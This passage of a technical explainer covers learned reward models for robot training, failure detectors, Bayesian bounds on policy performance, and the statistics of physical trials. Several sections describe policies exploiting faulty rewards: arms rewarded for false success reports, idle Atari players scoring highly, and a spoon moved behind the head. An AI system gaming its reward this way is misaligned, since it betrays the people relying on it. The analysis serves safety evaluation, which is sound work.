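Liang and colleagues did this with π0, a policy that turns random numbers into arm motions. They left π0 unchanged and trained a small second policy to choose the numbers. This limits distribution shift because the arm can perform only motions that π0 can generate. On a physical Franka arm, success at lifting a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack rose from 20% to 85% after about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer. With RoboReward, it reached 55%. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from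 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

These experiments also used the reward model to determine when the task was finished. In the bowl task, the policy lost a point at every step until the model reported success, though a progress score between 0 and 1 offset part of each loss. Any report of success ended the losses, so the policy benefited as much from a false report as from a true one. During practice, 45 of RoboReward's 51 reports of success were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right.

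RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm had picked up the wrong object or dropped the corn near the pot. The policy trained on its scores kept dropping corn into various parts of the dish rack. Here, a policy on real hardware settled into behaviour that its reward model wrongly scored as success. The case is less dramatic than the spinning arm in simulation because π0 already tended to drop the corn beside the pot, so training preserved an existing mistake and may not have introduced a new one.

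Researchers can also use a reward model to select a policy's training data, which avoids trial and error on the robot. Liang and colleagues cut 50 recordings of a two-armed robot into 615 segments. For each task they ranked the segments, either by Robometer's pairwise comparisons or by its progress scores, and kept the top 100. They then fine-tuned π0.5, a later version of π0, on the selected segments. These policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best competing selection. In a smaller check with known outcomes, the top five runs ranked by comparisons included one failed run for one of two tasks, while the top five ranked by progress scores included none for either task.

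### Marking the moment when progress is lost

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares moments within the same run, because a judgement that one run beats another does not show where the worse run went wrong. In a failed run, the robot may carry a cup most of the way to a shelf before dropping it, and in a successful one it may drop the cup and recover.

They first trained their model on about 20,000 hours of successful work, roughly three quarters of it by people and the rest by robots. They then collected about 99,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, of which 65% were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, marked where progress stalled, where the robot lost something it had achieved, and whether it recovered. A person independently marked each of the 72,592 recordings, and a third reviewer examined the disagreements. In one collection of 8,146 recordings, the person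 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time. The reviewers sided with the person in 1,079 of the disputed cases and with GPT-5.6 Sol in 230.

Event2Reward therefore still needs human work, but nobody has to decide whether a half-finished task is 40% or 50% complete. The annotator only has to mark that the cup was in the gripper at one moment and on the table at another. If the robot never recovers the cup, the training penalty is

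penalty = [max(0, p(after) − p(before) + 0.1)]²

where p is the predicted progress, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before the drop and 0.58 after it. The penalty is 0.08², or 0.0064, and it disappears only when the later score is at least 0.1 below the earlier one.

The policy receives the change in progress on top of the ordinary reward for completing the task:

reward = task reward + γ × p(next) − p(now)

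With γ close to 1, raising predicted progress from 0.50 to 0.60 adds about 0.1 points of reward, and dropping the cup, which lowers it from 0.60 to 0.30, subtracts about 0.3. If the model misses the drop and predicts 0.62, the policy receives about 0.02 points for dropping the cup.

This is the kind of shaping described earlier, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If γ is 1 and the model's score counts as zero once the run is over, the added terms sum to minus the starting progress score, whatever the robot did in between. The same holds with discounting. Errors in the progress scores can therefore slow learning badly, but they can't make a bad policy the best one, provided the task reward is correct. In the corn experiment, the reward model supplied both the progress scores and the judgement of success, so this guarantee did not apply.

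### Accurate comparisons that did not speed up learning

Nie and colleagues tested whether comparisons between runs or relations between moments give a more useful reward. They used four simulated household tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark whose simulator detects whether the robot has succeeded.

Every version of the reward model first trained on the same 2,000 successful runs. The preference and relation versions then used the same 2,559 extra runs, including 1,720 failures. For the preference version, a program paired a successful run with a failed run of the same task and trained a separate output to pick the success. For the relation version, the team used the marked events.

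They then trained policies with each reward model, using five random seeds per task and 1.2 million steps per policy. These policies added small corrections to the commands of an unchanged π0.5. The learning score is the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning and a better final result both raise it.

| What the reward model learned from | Learning score | Success at the end |
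|---|---|---|
| No reward model, task reward only | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Progress labels | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Progress labels and preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Progress labels and relations | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| Relations, without further progress labels | 8.3% | 17.9% |

The preferences brought no measurable benefit, although the model had learned them well. Its comparison output picked the successful run in 95.0% of unseen pairs, averaged over ten tasks, and in 98.3% on the four tasks in the table. As with the feeding arm, high accuracy did not produce a good policy, but the cause was partly different. This policy was trained on progress scores, which are a separate output from the comparisons, while the feeding arm's policy was trained on the same scores that had predicted the comparisons.

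Nie and colleagues also checked the progress scores directly, on runs where the robot lost something and never got it back. The model trained on progress labels alone gave a lower score after the loss in 42% of checks. Preferences raised this to 49% and relations to 54%, so even the best reward model in the table missed nearly half of these losses. The version trained further on relations alone reached 59%, but its scores within a run varied by only about 0.002, so the policy received almost no signal.

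The comparison output also depended on clip order. Over all the unseen pairs, it was right 92.6% of the time when the successful run came first and 99.3% when it came second. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this bias because it scores each clip separately. Teams that use a network that processes both clips together should test every pair in both orders.

The difference between 19.4% and 36.7% is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence from five seeds. But the team trained only one reward model of each kind, so the standard errors don't include variation between reward-model training runs. The extra recordings alone don't explain the gain, because a control with the same mix of data but no relation penalty scored 19.1%.

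The result also concerns a narrow kind of preference, success versus failure over a whole run. Robometer's reversed videos have progress targets that fall over time, which directly trains its progress output to predict lost progress. Liang and colleagues found that adding comparisons and failed runs did speed up policy learning on two simulated tasks.

In a broader simulated test of 40 tasks, the full Event2Reward model raised average success to 62.5%, from 44.4% with the task reward alone. Robometer, adapted with the same 200 recordings for each group of ten tasks, averaged 48.0%. In two of the four groups, policies trained with Robometer did worse than those trained without a reward model. One gap was small, but the other was ten percentage points (56.4% against 66.4%) and unlikely to be due to chance.

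Nie and colleagues also trained Franka arms for 30 minutes per run. On three precise insertion tasks, average success was 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the task reward alone. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. Each average covers nine training runs, with 20 test attempts per run. These rates measure task completion, not how hard an arm pressed on the socket before the plug went in.

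### Detecting failures during operation

A progress score can also help detect failures after training ends. Liang and colleagues take a short sequence of recent scores and compute their correlation with time. The program reports a failure if the correlation is clearly negative, below −0.5 in their examples.

A failure detector's true-positive rate is the share of failed runs that it flags, and its true-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it does not flag. The team measured both rates on 100 recorded runs of a Franka arm, 70 of which had failed, and averaged them over seven tasks.

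| Detector | True-positive rate | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 77% | 70% |
| RoboReward | 69% | 63% |
| VLAC, another robot reward model | 95% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 100% |

Robometer struck the best balance between detecting failures and avoiding false alarms, but it missed nearly a quarter of the failures and raised an alarm in three out of ten successful runs. On towel folding, it detected 54% of failures and raised no alarm in 56% of successful runs, little better than chance.

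After a missed failure, a robot arm carries on with its task, for example by stirring a pot it has knocked over. A false alarm stops useful work and calls somebody over, and people who get many false alarms start to ignore alarms. Stopping can also be dangerous for a drone in flight or a legged robot in mid-step.

False alarms become more of a problem as the policy improves. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of runs and Robometer's rates stay the same as in the table. In 1,000 runs, it would catch about 38 of the 50 failures but also flag 285 of the 950 successes, so only about one alarm in eight would be real.

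The alarm may also come too late. Half of the failures in the test were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and the progress score decreases only after the object has fallen, so the alarm can limit what happens next but can't prevent the failure itself. Its threshold also has no guarantee, unlike the conformal method described earlier. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train Robometer to recognise safety-critical states, and suggest adding a separate output for them.

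### Treating an intervention as a preference

A person watching the robot can act before the spill. *OHP-RL*, which treats such interventions as preferences, records the command that the person gives a Franka arm as better than the one the policy had proposed at the same moment. It doesn't fit a reward model to these pairs. Instead, it adds a term to the policy's training:

loss = β × (distance to the person's command − distance to the rejected command)

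Lowering this loss moves the policy's command towards the person's and away from the one it replaced. The program learns the weight β for each situation from an estimate of how much future task reward each command would lead to. It gives the person's command more influence where that command still looks better than what the policy would now do, because a correction that helped a clumsy policy can hold it back once it improves. With β fixed at 0.5, success at pressing a bell was 76%, compared with 100% for the full method.

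The study tested three tasks without human help after training:

| Task | *OHP-RL* | SILRI, which imitates the corrections | HIL-SERL, which adds them to its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% |

On the sandbag task, *OHP-RL* had a negligible advantage over SILRI when the person steered the arm close to the right path. When the person only moved the arm away from danger, success fell to 52% with *OHP-RL* and to 30% with SILRI. The smaller drop is useful because people can keep the arm out of trouble more easily than they can demonstrate the ideal motion. But the preferences could not replace the task reward. Without that reward, success on the bell task, the easiest, fell to 34%.

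The timing of an intervention is also informative. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. For one set of comparisons, they assumed that each moment leading up to the intervention was worse than the previous one, since the person eventually ran out of patience. For another, they assumed that the corrected motion was better than the one the robot had planned.

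The program used the corrections to estimate where the person wanted the object to go, and it was much more accurate when it compared the two motions moment by moment than when it compared them as wholes. Its error, measured by how far its probabilities were from the right answer, was 0.07 instead of 0.70. This fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that a robot learns more from local comparisons than from a judgment of a whole run.

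The comparisons from before the intervention were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. That is not yet a usable warning, because the program knew the true goal and, since every test run contained a correction, did not have to predict whether the person would intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to train a policy.

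Interventions cover cases that a fixed dataset can't, because they come from situations the current policy has just reached. But they capture only errors that a person notices in time, and a run may have no interventions simply because the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

### Whether broad data closes the coverage gap

Training on data from many robots covers more objects, rooms, camera angles and machines. Robometer could rank runs on arms that were not in its training data, which the feeding arm's reward model could not have done.

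The training data cover failures much less thoroughly. Collections that mix successes with failures make up about 13% of Robometer's recordings, and nearly three quarters of those recordings come from simulators. Event2Reward's collection has far more real failures, but they come from policies that other teams happened to be testing. A policy trained on the new reward model may fail in ways that none of those policies did, as the simulated arms did when they learned to spin or twirl.

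Both models also benefit from data from the setting where they will be used. Robometer's tau on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, rose from 0.44 to about 0.79 after Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on that collection. For the trials on Franka arms, Nie and colleagues adapted their model with five successful and five flawed runs of each task. Marking the events in the flawed runs took only about a minute per task, so a team probably shouldn't skip this step.

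Liang and colleagues list contact forces, grasp stability and how much an object gives among the things Robometer can't detect until they cause a visible change. Training on more video would not solve this, because cameras don't record them. For example, more recordings of plugs going into sockets would not show which plug was about to crack its housing.

Unlike a single-task model, a shared model also depends on how the instruction is worded. When Liang and colleagues scored a robot making coffee, a brief instruction produced progress scores that stalled and sometimes fell as the work went on. A detailed instruction, which included steps such as closing the lid and placing the cup, produced scores that rose steadily. A policy trained under the brief instruction could lose reward for doing the job properly, so engineers need to test the instruction's wording as well as the robot.

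## Bounding a policy's performance when the true reward is unknown

A reward model gives a finished policy a single score, which may be wrong. Other rewards would fit the same comparisons about as well, and some may give the policy a far lower score. A team can score the policy under thousands of these rewards to see how bad it could plausibly be. FREEHAND, the pessimistic algorithm from the coverage proofs, uses the worst case to choose a policy. Most of the methods below instead evaluate an existing policy and give more weight to rewards that fit the comparisons better.

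### Sampling rewards that fit the comparisons

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made this practical with a method called Bayesian REX. It starts by training a neural network to summarise each moment of the recorded runs as 64 numbers, called features. Much of this training needs no labels. The network learns, for example, to predict which action links two moments and how much time separates them. It then stays fixed, and the reward for a moment s is a weighted sum of its features φ(s):

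reward = w · φ(s)

To find weights w that fit the comparisons, the program takes a random walk:

1. It starts from random weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1.
2. It changes the weights slightly at random and rescales them.
3. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to compute how probable the recorded choices are under the old and new weights.
4. If the new weights make the choices more probable, it moves to them. If they make the choices a third as probable, it moves one time in three and otherwise stays put.

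Over many steps, the walk visits weights roughly in proportion to how well they explain the choices, so the visited weights form a sample of plausible rewards. With 66 comparisons, generating 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop. An older method, which has to find the best policy for every candidate reward, took more than ten hours to generate one.

Scoring a policy also takes little computation. The team runs it 100 times and averages the total of each feature. Multiplying those averages by each set of weights gives the policy's average score under every sampled reward, with no further trials.

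### A low quantile instead of the mean

Bayesian REX sorts the policy's scores under the sampled rewards and reports the 5% quantile, a score the policy matches or exceeds under at least 95% of those rewards. In finance, this measure is called value at risk.

Suppose policy A scores 8 under 90% of the sampled rewards and −20 under the other 10%, while policy B scores 5 under all of them. A has the higher mean, 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. But A's 5% quantile is −20 and B's is 5, so a cautious team would choose B.

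The 5% refers to rewards, not runs. As with the coverage bounds, a policy with an excellent bound can therefore still have an occasional terrible run. The bound's scale is also arbitrary because the program fixes the size of the weights, so a bound of 30 means little until the team compares it with the bound of a policy whose quality it knows.

### Idle players in five Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games and small grid worlds, but not on physical tasks. For each game, they ranked 12 mediocre runs by their true scores, which gave 66 pairwise comparisons. They evaluated four policies saved at different stages of ordinary training, plus one that did nothing. In some games, doing nothing keeps the player alive until the software stops the game after about 100,000 steps.

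The table compares the idle policy with the best of the four trained ones in the three games where the mean was misleading.

| Game and policy | Mean | 5% quantile | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest, trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
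| Seaquest, idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

Idling has the highest mean in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest. The quantile clearly shows that idling is a poor policy in Beam Rider. In Breakout, idling's quantile is below those of three trained policies but above that of the weakest, even though the weakest scored about 2 points. In Seaquest, the bound fails completely. In the other two games, Enduro and Space Invaders, the idle policy already had the lowest mean.

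Dividing each policy's score by the length of its games helps explain the Seaquest result. At least 95% of the sampled rewards gave idling about 0.008 points per step or more, and the corresponding quantile for the trained policy was 0.011. But the idling games lasted 44 times as long, so a small per-step error shared by nearly all the sampled rewards added up to a huge score.

The bound can also reject a good policy. In Breakout, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, ten times as much as the best of the four, but its quantile was −370.2. The best ranked run had scored only 32, so the comparisons contained little information about such skilful play. After Brown and colleagues added one run of this policy and one idle run to the ranking, the quantiles changed to 289.1 for the policy and −13.5 for idling. A low bound can therefore be a reason to show people the behaviour,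 not only to reject it. Adding one idle recording also corrected the ranking in Seaquest, but the bound there had been high, so there was no such warning.

The most worrying result for robotics comes from a further test on Beam Rider, which used the first 2,000 steps of each game. A policy trained on the learned reward had a quantile of 38.1 and a true score of 649, while one trained on the true score had a quantile of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135. The bound therefore ranked the worse policy higher. Training on the learned reward favours behaviour that the sampled rewards overrate, and the bound is computed from those same samples. The bound did give the lowest rank to a policy that survived by moving quickly left and right between the enemies' lines of fire but scored only about 2 points.

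Methods that estimate uncertainty with less computation had different faults. An ensemble of five networks ranked the idle policy below the four trained ones in every game, including Seaquest. But in Beam Rider and Breakout, it gave the best trained policy the lowest bound of the four. Its quantile mixed disagreement between networks with variation between individual runs, which may partly explain this misranking. Dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network, gave the idle policy a higher bound than all four trained policies in three of the five games.

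### Training on the worst cases

The quantile can expose a bad policy, but it is a poor training target. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) explain in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that this is because optimising it directly is computationally hard in general, and because it ignores how low the values below the cut-off are. If the rewards that gave policy A −20 made up 4% of the sample instead of 10%, its 5% quantile would jump from −20 to 8, although a value of −20 would still be possible.

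They use the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the average over the worst 5%. In the 4% case, that worst twentieth consists of four parts at −20 and one part at 8, so A's CVaR is −14.4. The training target combines this with the mean:

target = λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The team chooses λ between 0 and 1. In the original example, A has a mean of 5.2 and a CVaR of −20, while B has 5 for both. A scores higher only if λ is above about 0.992, so even a small weight on CVaR favours B. Planning only for the least favourable reward can be too pessimistic, because one implausible reward may determine the choice of policy. Averaging over the worst 5% of rewards reduces its influence.

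*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced this target for problems with a small number of situations and actions. Javed and colleagues extended it to continuous motion. After each batch of runs, their program scores the runs under every sampled reward and finds the cut-off for the worst 5% of scores. It then adjusts the policy to raise the mean score, with extra weight on the rewards that score at or below the cut-off. This takes more computation than ordinary training but no more trials, which matters on a robot.

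The program can also measure each score relative to a demonstrator's score under the same reward. As with FREEHAND's reference policy, this cancels any constant that the comparisons leave undetermined. But a policy trained to do well on a set of sampled rewards should have a good CVaR on that set, so that CVaR is no longer an independent check. Drawing new samples from the same comparisons would only partly help, since they would share most of the original samples' errors.

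### Deciding when people have provided enough data

The spread of scores can also tell a team when to stop asking people for help. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a stopping rule for robots that learn from demonstrations. It measures how far the robot's policy falls short of the best one, on a scale set by a policy that acts at random:

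shortfall = (best score − robot's score) / (best score − random policy's score)

If the best policy earns 100, the robot 80 and the random policy 0, the shortfall is 0.2. The program computes the shortfall under every sampled reward and stops requesting input once the 95% quantile is below a user-set limit. A larger shortfall is worse, so the cautious choice is a high quantile.

With a small sample, the estimate of that quantile could be too low by chance. With 100 sampled rewards, the program therefore uses the 99th smallest shortfall instead of the 95th. The 99th value is below the true quantile only if at least 99 of the 100 draws are, which has a probability of about 4%. It is therefore an upper limit on the true quantile more than 95% of the time.

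Trinh and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules on four simulated tasks, including driving and landing a spacecraft. One stopped once the policy stayed the same after several new demonstrations. It often stopped too early, since repetitive demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. The other stopped once the policy matched a held-out set of demonstrated actions. It was about as accurate as the new rule but needed more demonstrations.

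In a study with 11 people, the new rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the situations in a grid world and 25% in the driving task. The other two rules needed them in 45% and 64% of situations in the grid world, and 69% and 60% in the driving task. Participants also rated the new rule's policies higher on average, but that difference could be due to chance. In simulation, the rule wrongly indicated success less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were poor.

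The rule needs only a sample of plausible rewards, so it should also work with comparisons. It is hard to apply on a real robot because computing the best score requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward. Trinh and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation and stops once the policy probably beats a known baseline by a chosen percentage. But a percentage means little when comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. A score of 12 beats 10 by 20%, but if 100 is added to both, the gain falls below 2%. If all runs have the same length, using a difference in points avoids this problem.

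### A driving test for reward models

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing a robot with a short set of questions about which of two runs is better. If the robot answers them all correctly, the test certifies that the behaviour that is best by the robot's own reward is also best for the person.

The idea depends on the person and the robot both valuing a run by a weighted sum of the same features. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the feature totals of two runs, with a better than b, and let w′ be the robot's weights. The robot answers correctly if

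w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

This condition cuts the space of possible weights in half. With enough questions, only weights that lead to the right behaviour remain. The program then shortens the test by deleting every question whose answer follows from the others.

In one example, a grid has a goal worth 50 points, ordinary squares worth −1 and water worth −50. Two questions are enough: whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares to water.

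The proof also assumes that the robot acts perfectly according to its own reward. Without this assumption, no finite number of checks on a policy's actions can prove that it always acts correctly. A policy that makes the right choice 99% of the time would pass 100 independent checks about 37% of the time. In practice, a robotics team would use the questions to test the reward model. Passing would provide little evidence about a policy whose training had failed, as it did for the simulated half-cheetah.

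Brown and colleagues tried the exam on grid worlds and simulated driving, again without a physical robot. In the driving test, a program answered as the person. The best exams classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of 100 questions. A classification counted as correct if it predicted whether the reward would agree with the person's reward on a much larger set of comparisons, usually more than 1,000. The exam is therefore a more efficient version of the held-out accuracy test that the feeding arm's reward model passed, and it does not measure how well a trained policy drives.

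The researchers also ran a small pilot with their own preferences, using a set of rewards chosen so that about half would be acceptable. Accuracy peaked at 72%. They judged each reward by watching one of its best trajectories and deciding whether it looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this test leaves out situations that a reasonable policy rarely reaches, which for a robot include many of the dangerous ones.

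They also prove that two tests can be enough for all environments with the same situations and reward, even if the robot moves differently in each. But the tester must be able to build any environment and observe the robot's entire policy in it. A simulator might allow part of this, but testers in a laboratory cannot change gravity and friction at will.

### Calibrated comparisons and conformal guarantees

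The sampling method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also varies the earlier layers of the network, which Bayesian REX keeps fixed. On recorded simulated control tasks, it was at least as well calibrated as four other ways of estimating uncertainty. When a calibrated model gives a clip an 80% chance of being preferred, that clip is preferred about 80% of the time.

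Calibration on comparisons does not guarantee a calibrated bound on a policy's performance. In the spoon example, the two candidate rewards are equally well calibrated on frontal comparisons but assign completely different values to a spoon behind the head.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* presents a conformal alarm that can switch the robot to a backup safety mode. People calibrate the alarm by stopping unsafe runs, but its guarantee does not bound the error in a reward learned from comparisons. Calibrating such a bound in the same way would require true rewards for some runs, which a team with a real robot does not have. The team could calibrate against people's grades of complete runs instead, but the bound would then apply only to what the graders noticed, on runs like those they saw.

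### Blind spots that every sample shares

A sample of rewards, like an ensemble, cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose a feeding robot's only feature is x, the spoon's signed distance in front of the mouth in centimetres. With the size of the weight fixed at 1, the reward is either x or −x, and a few comparisons of frontal approaches rule out x, so every remaining sample is −x. A policy that leaves the spoon 20 cm behind the mouth then scores 20 under every sample, so its mean and 5% quantile are both 20. If the true reward is minus the distance to the mouth, the policy's true score is −20.

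Adding the unsigned distance as a second feature changes the result. The reward becomes

reward = −a·x − b·|x|, with a² + b² = 1

In front of the mouth, this equals −(a + b)x, so frontal comparisons can show that a + b is positive but not how that sum is split between a and b. If all such weights are equally likely, the same policy has a mean of 0 and a 5% quantile of about −28. Stopping at the mouth scores 0 under every sample, so it now has the better bound. Without the second feature, drawing 100,000 more samples would change nothing, and collecting more frontal comparisons would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

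The feeding arm whose reward model received no information about the food would have the same problem, because the bound would not fall when the arm spilled the food. Brown and colleagues state that the Bayesian REX bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk has explored enough and the preferences are accurate. They leave detecting missing features to future work.

The assumed model of the rater can also be wrong in every sample. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) points out that methods based on CVaR make the robot cautious but do not model how raters treat risk. Suppose a rater compares a fast motion that spills a drink 1% of the time with a slow motion that never does, and treats the 1% as though it were 5%. A program that assumes the rater used the stated 1% will infer that a spill is five times as bad as the rater thinks. If the rater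 instead ignored small risks, the program would underestimate how bad the rater thinks a spill is, which is the more dangerous error.

A team can look for shared blind spots by grading policies it already knows are bad, as Brown and colleagues did with the idle players. For a feeding robot, these could include an arm that never moves, one that delivers an empty spoon and, in simulation, one that carries the spoon past the mouth. If any of them gets a high bound, the team needs another feature, another sensor or comparisons that include that behaviour. It should also grade runs of equal length where it can. In Space Invaders, a player who hid without shooting got a higher bound than one who shot only some of the aliens, mainly because the hiding player survived longer. The order reversed when Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps.

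## Trials, safety distances and rules before deployment

Every bound of this kind depends on a set of rewards that may all be wrong in the same way. Physical trials avoid this problem because they don't need a reward model. A team runs the finished policy many times and counts the failures. Errors in the learned reward don't affect the accuracy of the count, as long as people can recognise a failure.

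### What a clean set of trials can establish

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of runs and no run affects another. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 59 runs and a failure rate of 5%, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team that sees 59 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 5%. In general,

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

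| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound is about 3/n, where n is the number of trials, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many trials. Even 299 trials without a failure are only modest evidence that a feeding robot is reliable, because they are compatible with one failure in 100 spoonfuls, which could mean a failure every day or two.

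Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to 93 to support a failure rate below 5%, and 473 for 1%, and the team must decide to allow it before testing starts. If the team instead restarts the count after every failure, a policy that fails 5% of the time will eventually produce 59 clean runs in a row, after about 392 trials on average. Testing several saved versions of a policy also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If ten versions each fail 5% of the time and each gets 59 trials, there is a 39% chance that at least one has a clean record. A team that picks a version because it did well in trials should test it again in a new set of trials.

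Different formulas also give slightly different bounds, though the choice of formula matters much less than the number of trials. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, reports that 20 successes in 20 trials put the true success rate above 83.2%, while the table above implies 86.1%. *Physical AI* uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. For ten successes in ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates a lower limit of 72% using the Wilson interval, an approximate formula.

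In that paper, software generates robot policies automatically, and each of the ten trials generates and trains a policy from scratch, so the interval describes the training process. Most robot trials instead test one finished policy repeatedly, and the resulting bound applies only to that policy. If the team adds 50 comparisons, refits the reward model and retrains, it has a new, untested policy. *Physical AI* points out that even changing how often the controller issues commands, or how much of the recent past it receives as input, alters the system under test.

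The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose one run in 100 takes place on a wet floor and the robot always falls there. If the team draws 59 runs at random from everyday use, there is a 55% chance that none of them is on a wet floor. If it tests only in a dry laboratory, it will never see the problem. Testing 59 times on wet floors would support a separate bound for wet floors, which is more useful than one overall figure that may not reflect those falls.

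Trials may also be less independent than they look, because they share a set-up, an operator or a long stretch of continuous running. Suppose a team tests a robot six times in each of ten kitchens and, in the extreme case, the outcome depends only on the kitchen. Sixty runs without a failure then provide only as much evidence as ten independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 5%.

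Few of the robot experiments described so far come close to these numbers. Even the Spot policy with the fewest near-collisions, two in 20 trials, has a 95% upper confidence bound of 28% on its near-collision rate.

### Comparing two policies with few trials

Teams more often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, which usually takes even more trials. If one policy succeeds in 60% of 20 trials and the other in 70%, the standard error of the difference is 15 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true gap of that size four times out of five would take about 350 trials of each policy. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that robot evaluations often have only 10 to 60 trials.

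They propose a test, N-SCORE, that lets the team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Each run gets a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. The test keeps a running total X, which starts at 1. After one run of each policy,

new X = old X × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, works like the size of a bet on the new policy, and the program must choose it before each pair of runs. If the new policy is no better, X stays the same or falls on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore check X after every pair and stop when it reaches 20, while keeping the risk of falsely claiming that the new policy is better at or below 5%. If ξ is fixed at 0.5 and the new policy always completes 90% of the task while the old one always completes 40%, X grows by a factor of 1.25 with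 each pair and passes 20 after 14 pairs.

Snyder and colleagues replayed the test on existing recordings of five tasks on real robots, with up to 50 runs per policy on each task, 500 in all. When runs were scored only as successes or failures, the best test that allows early stopping needed 376 runs and reached a decision on two tasks. With partial credit, N-SCORE needed 286 runs and reached a decision on four. An older general-purpose test needed 260 with the same partial credit, so the more detailed scores explain most of the reduction in runs on these tasks. On one simulated task, sorting fruit, partial credit cut the runs needed from 77 to 18 per policy.

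But partial credit can favor the wrong policy. An arm that always carries a cup 80% of the way and then drops it scores 0.8, while one that delivers the cup half the time and otherwise stays still scores 0.5, though it is more useful and breaks nothing. N-SCORE also accepts any score with known limits, including a learned reward. It would then show only that the new policy earns more learned reward, which was also true of the feeding arm that moved the spoon behind the head. Partial credit is suitable for choosing between designs, but a decision to deploy should be based on counted failures.

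Statistical tests cannot correct for carelessly run trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes the field's standard protocol. The team writes down the success criteria before the runs, and someone who did not write them scores the results. The team overlays camera images to give each policy the same starting arrangement, and alternates the policies within a session so that the scorer doesn't know which one is running. It reports counts and the uncertainty in the success rate. The acrobatic drone flights were reported without any counts and met little of this standard.

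### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, and a few real ones can correct for some of the simulator's errors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that pairs each real trial with a simulated one from the same starting arrangement. Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 50 real trials and 92% of the paired simulated trials. If it then succeeds in 90% of 10,000 further simulated trials, subtracting the 12-point gap gives an estimated real success rate of 78%.

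Pairing hardware trials with simulated ones reduces the number of hardware trials needed only if the difference between paired results varies less than the hardware results do. A simulator that overestimates success by a constant amount is easy to correct. The saving is at most about a quarter of the hardware trials, and there is none when the paired results are uncorrelated.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to produce intervals that contain the true average performance with a chosen probability, for any number of real trials. But this guarantee applies only to the average. A joint that jams once in 1,000 real runs and never in simulation will probably not jam in 50 real trials, and adding simulated runs will not reveal the problem.

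### How many miles a safe car would need

Driving is a clear example of a task whose worst failures are rare. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as before, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 14 years to cover that distance.

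*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that showing how reliably self-driving cars avoid deaths and injuries could take anywhere from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles on the road. It concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

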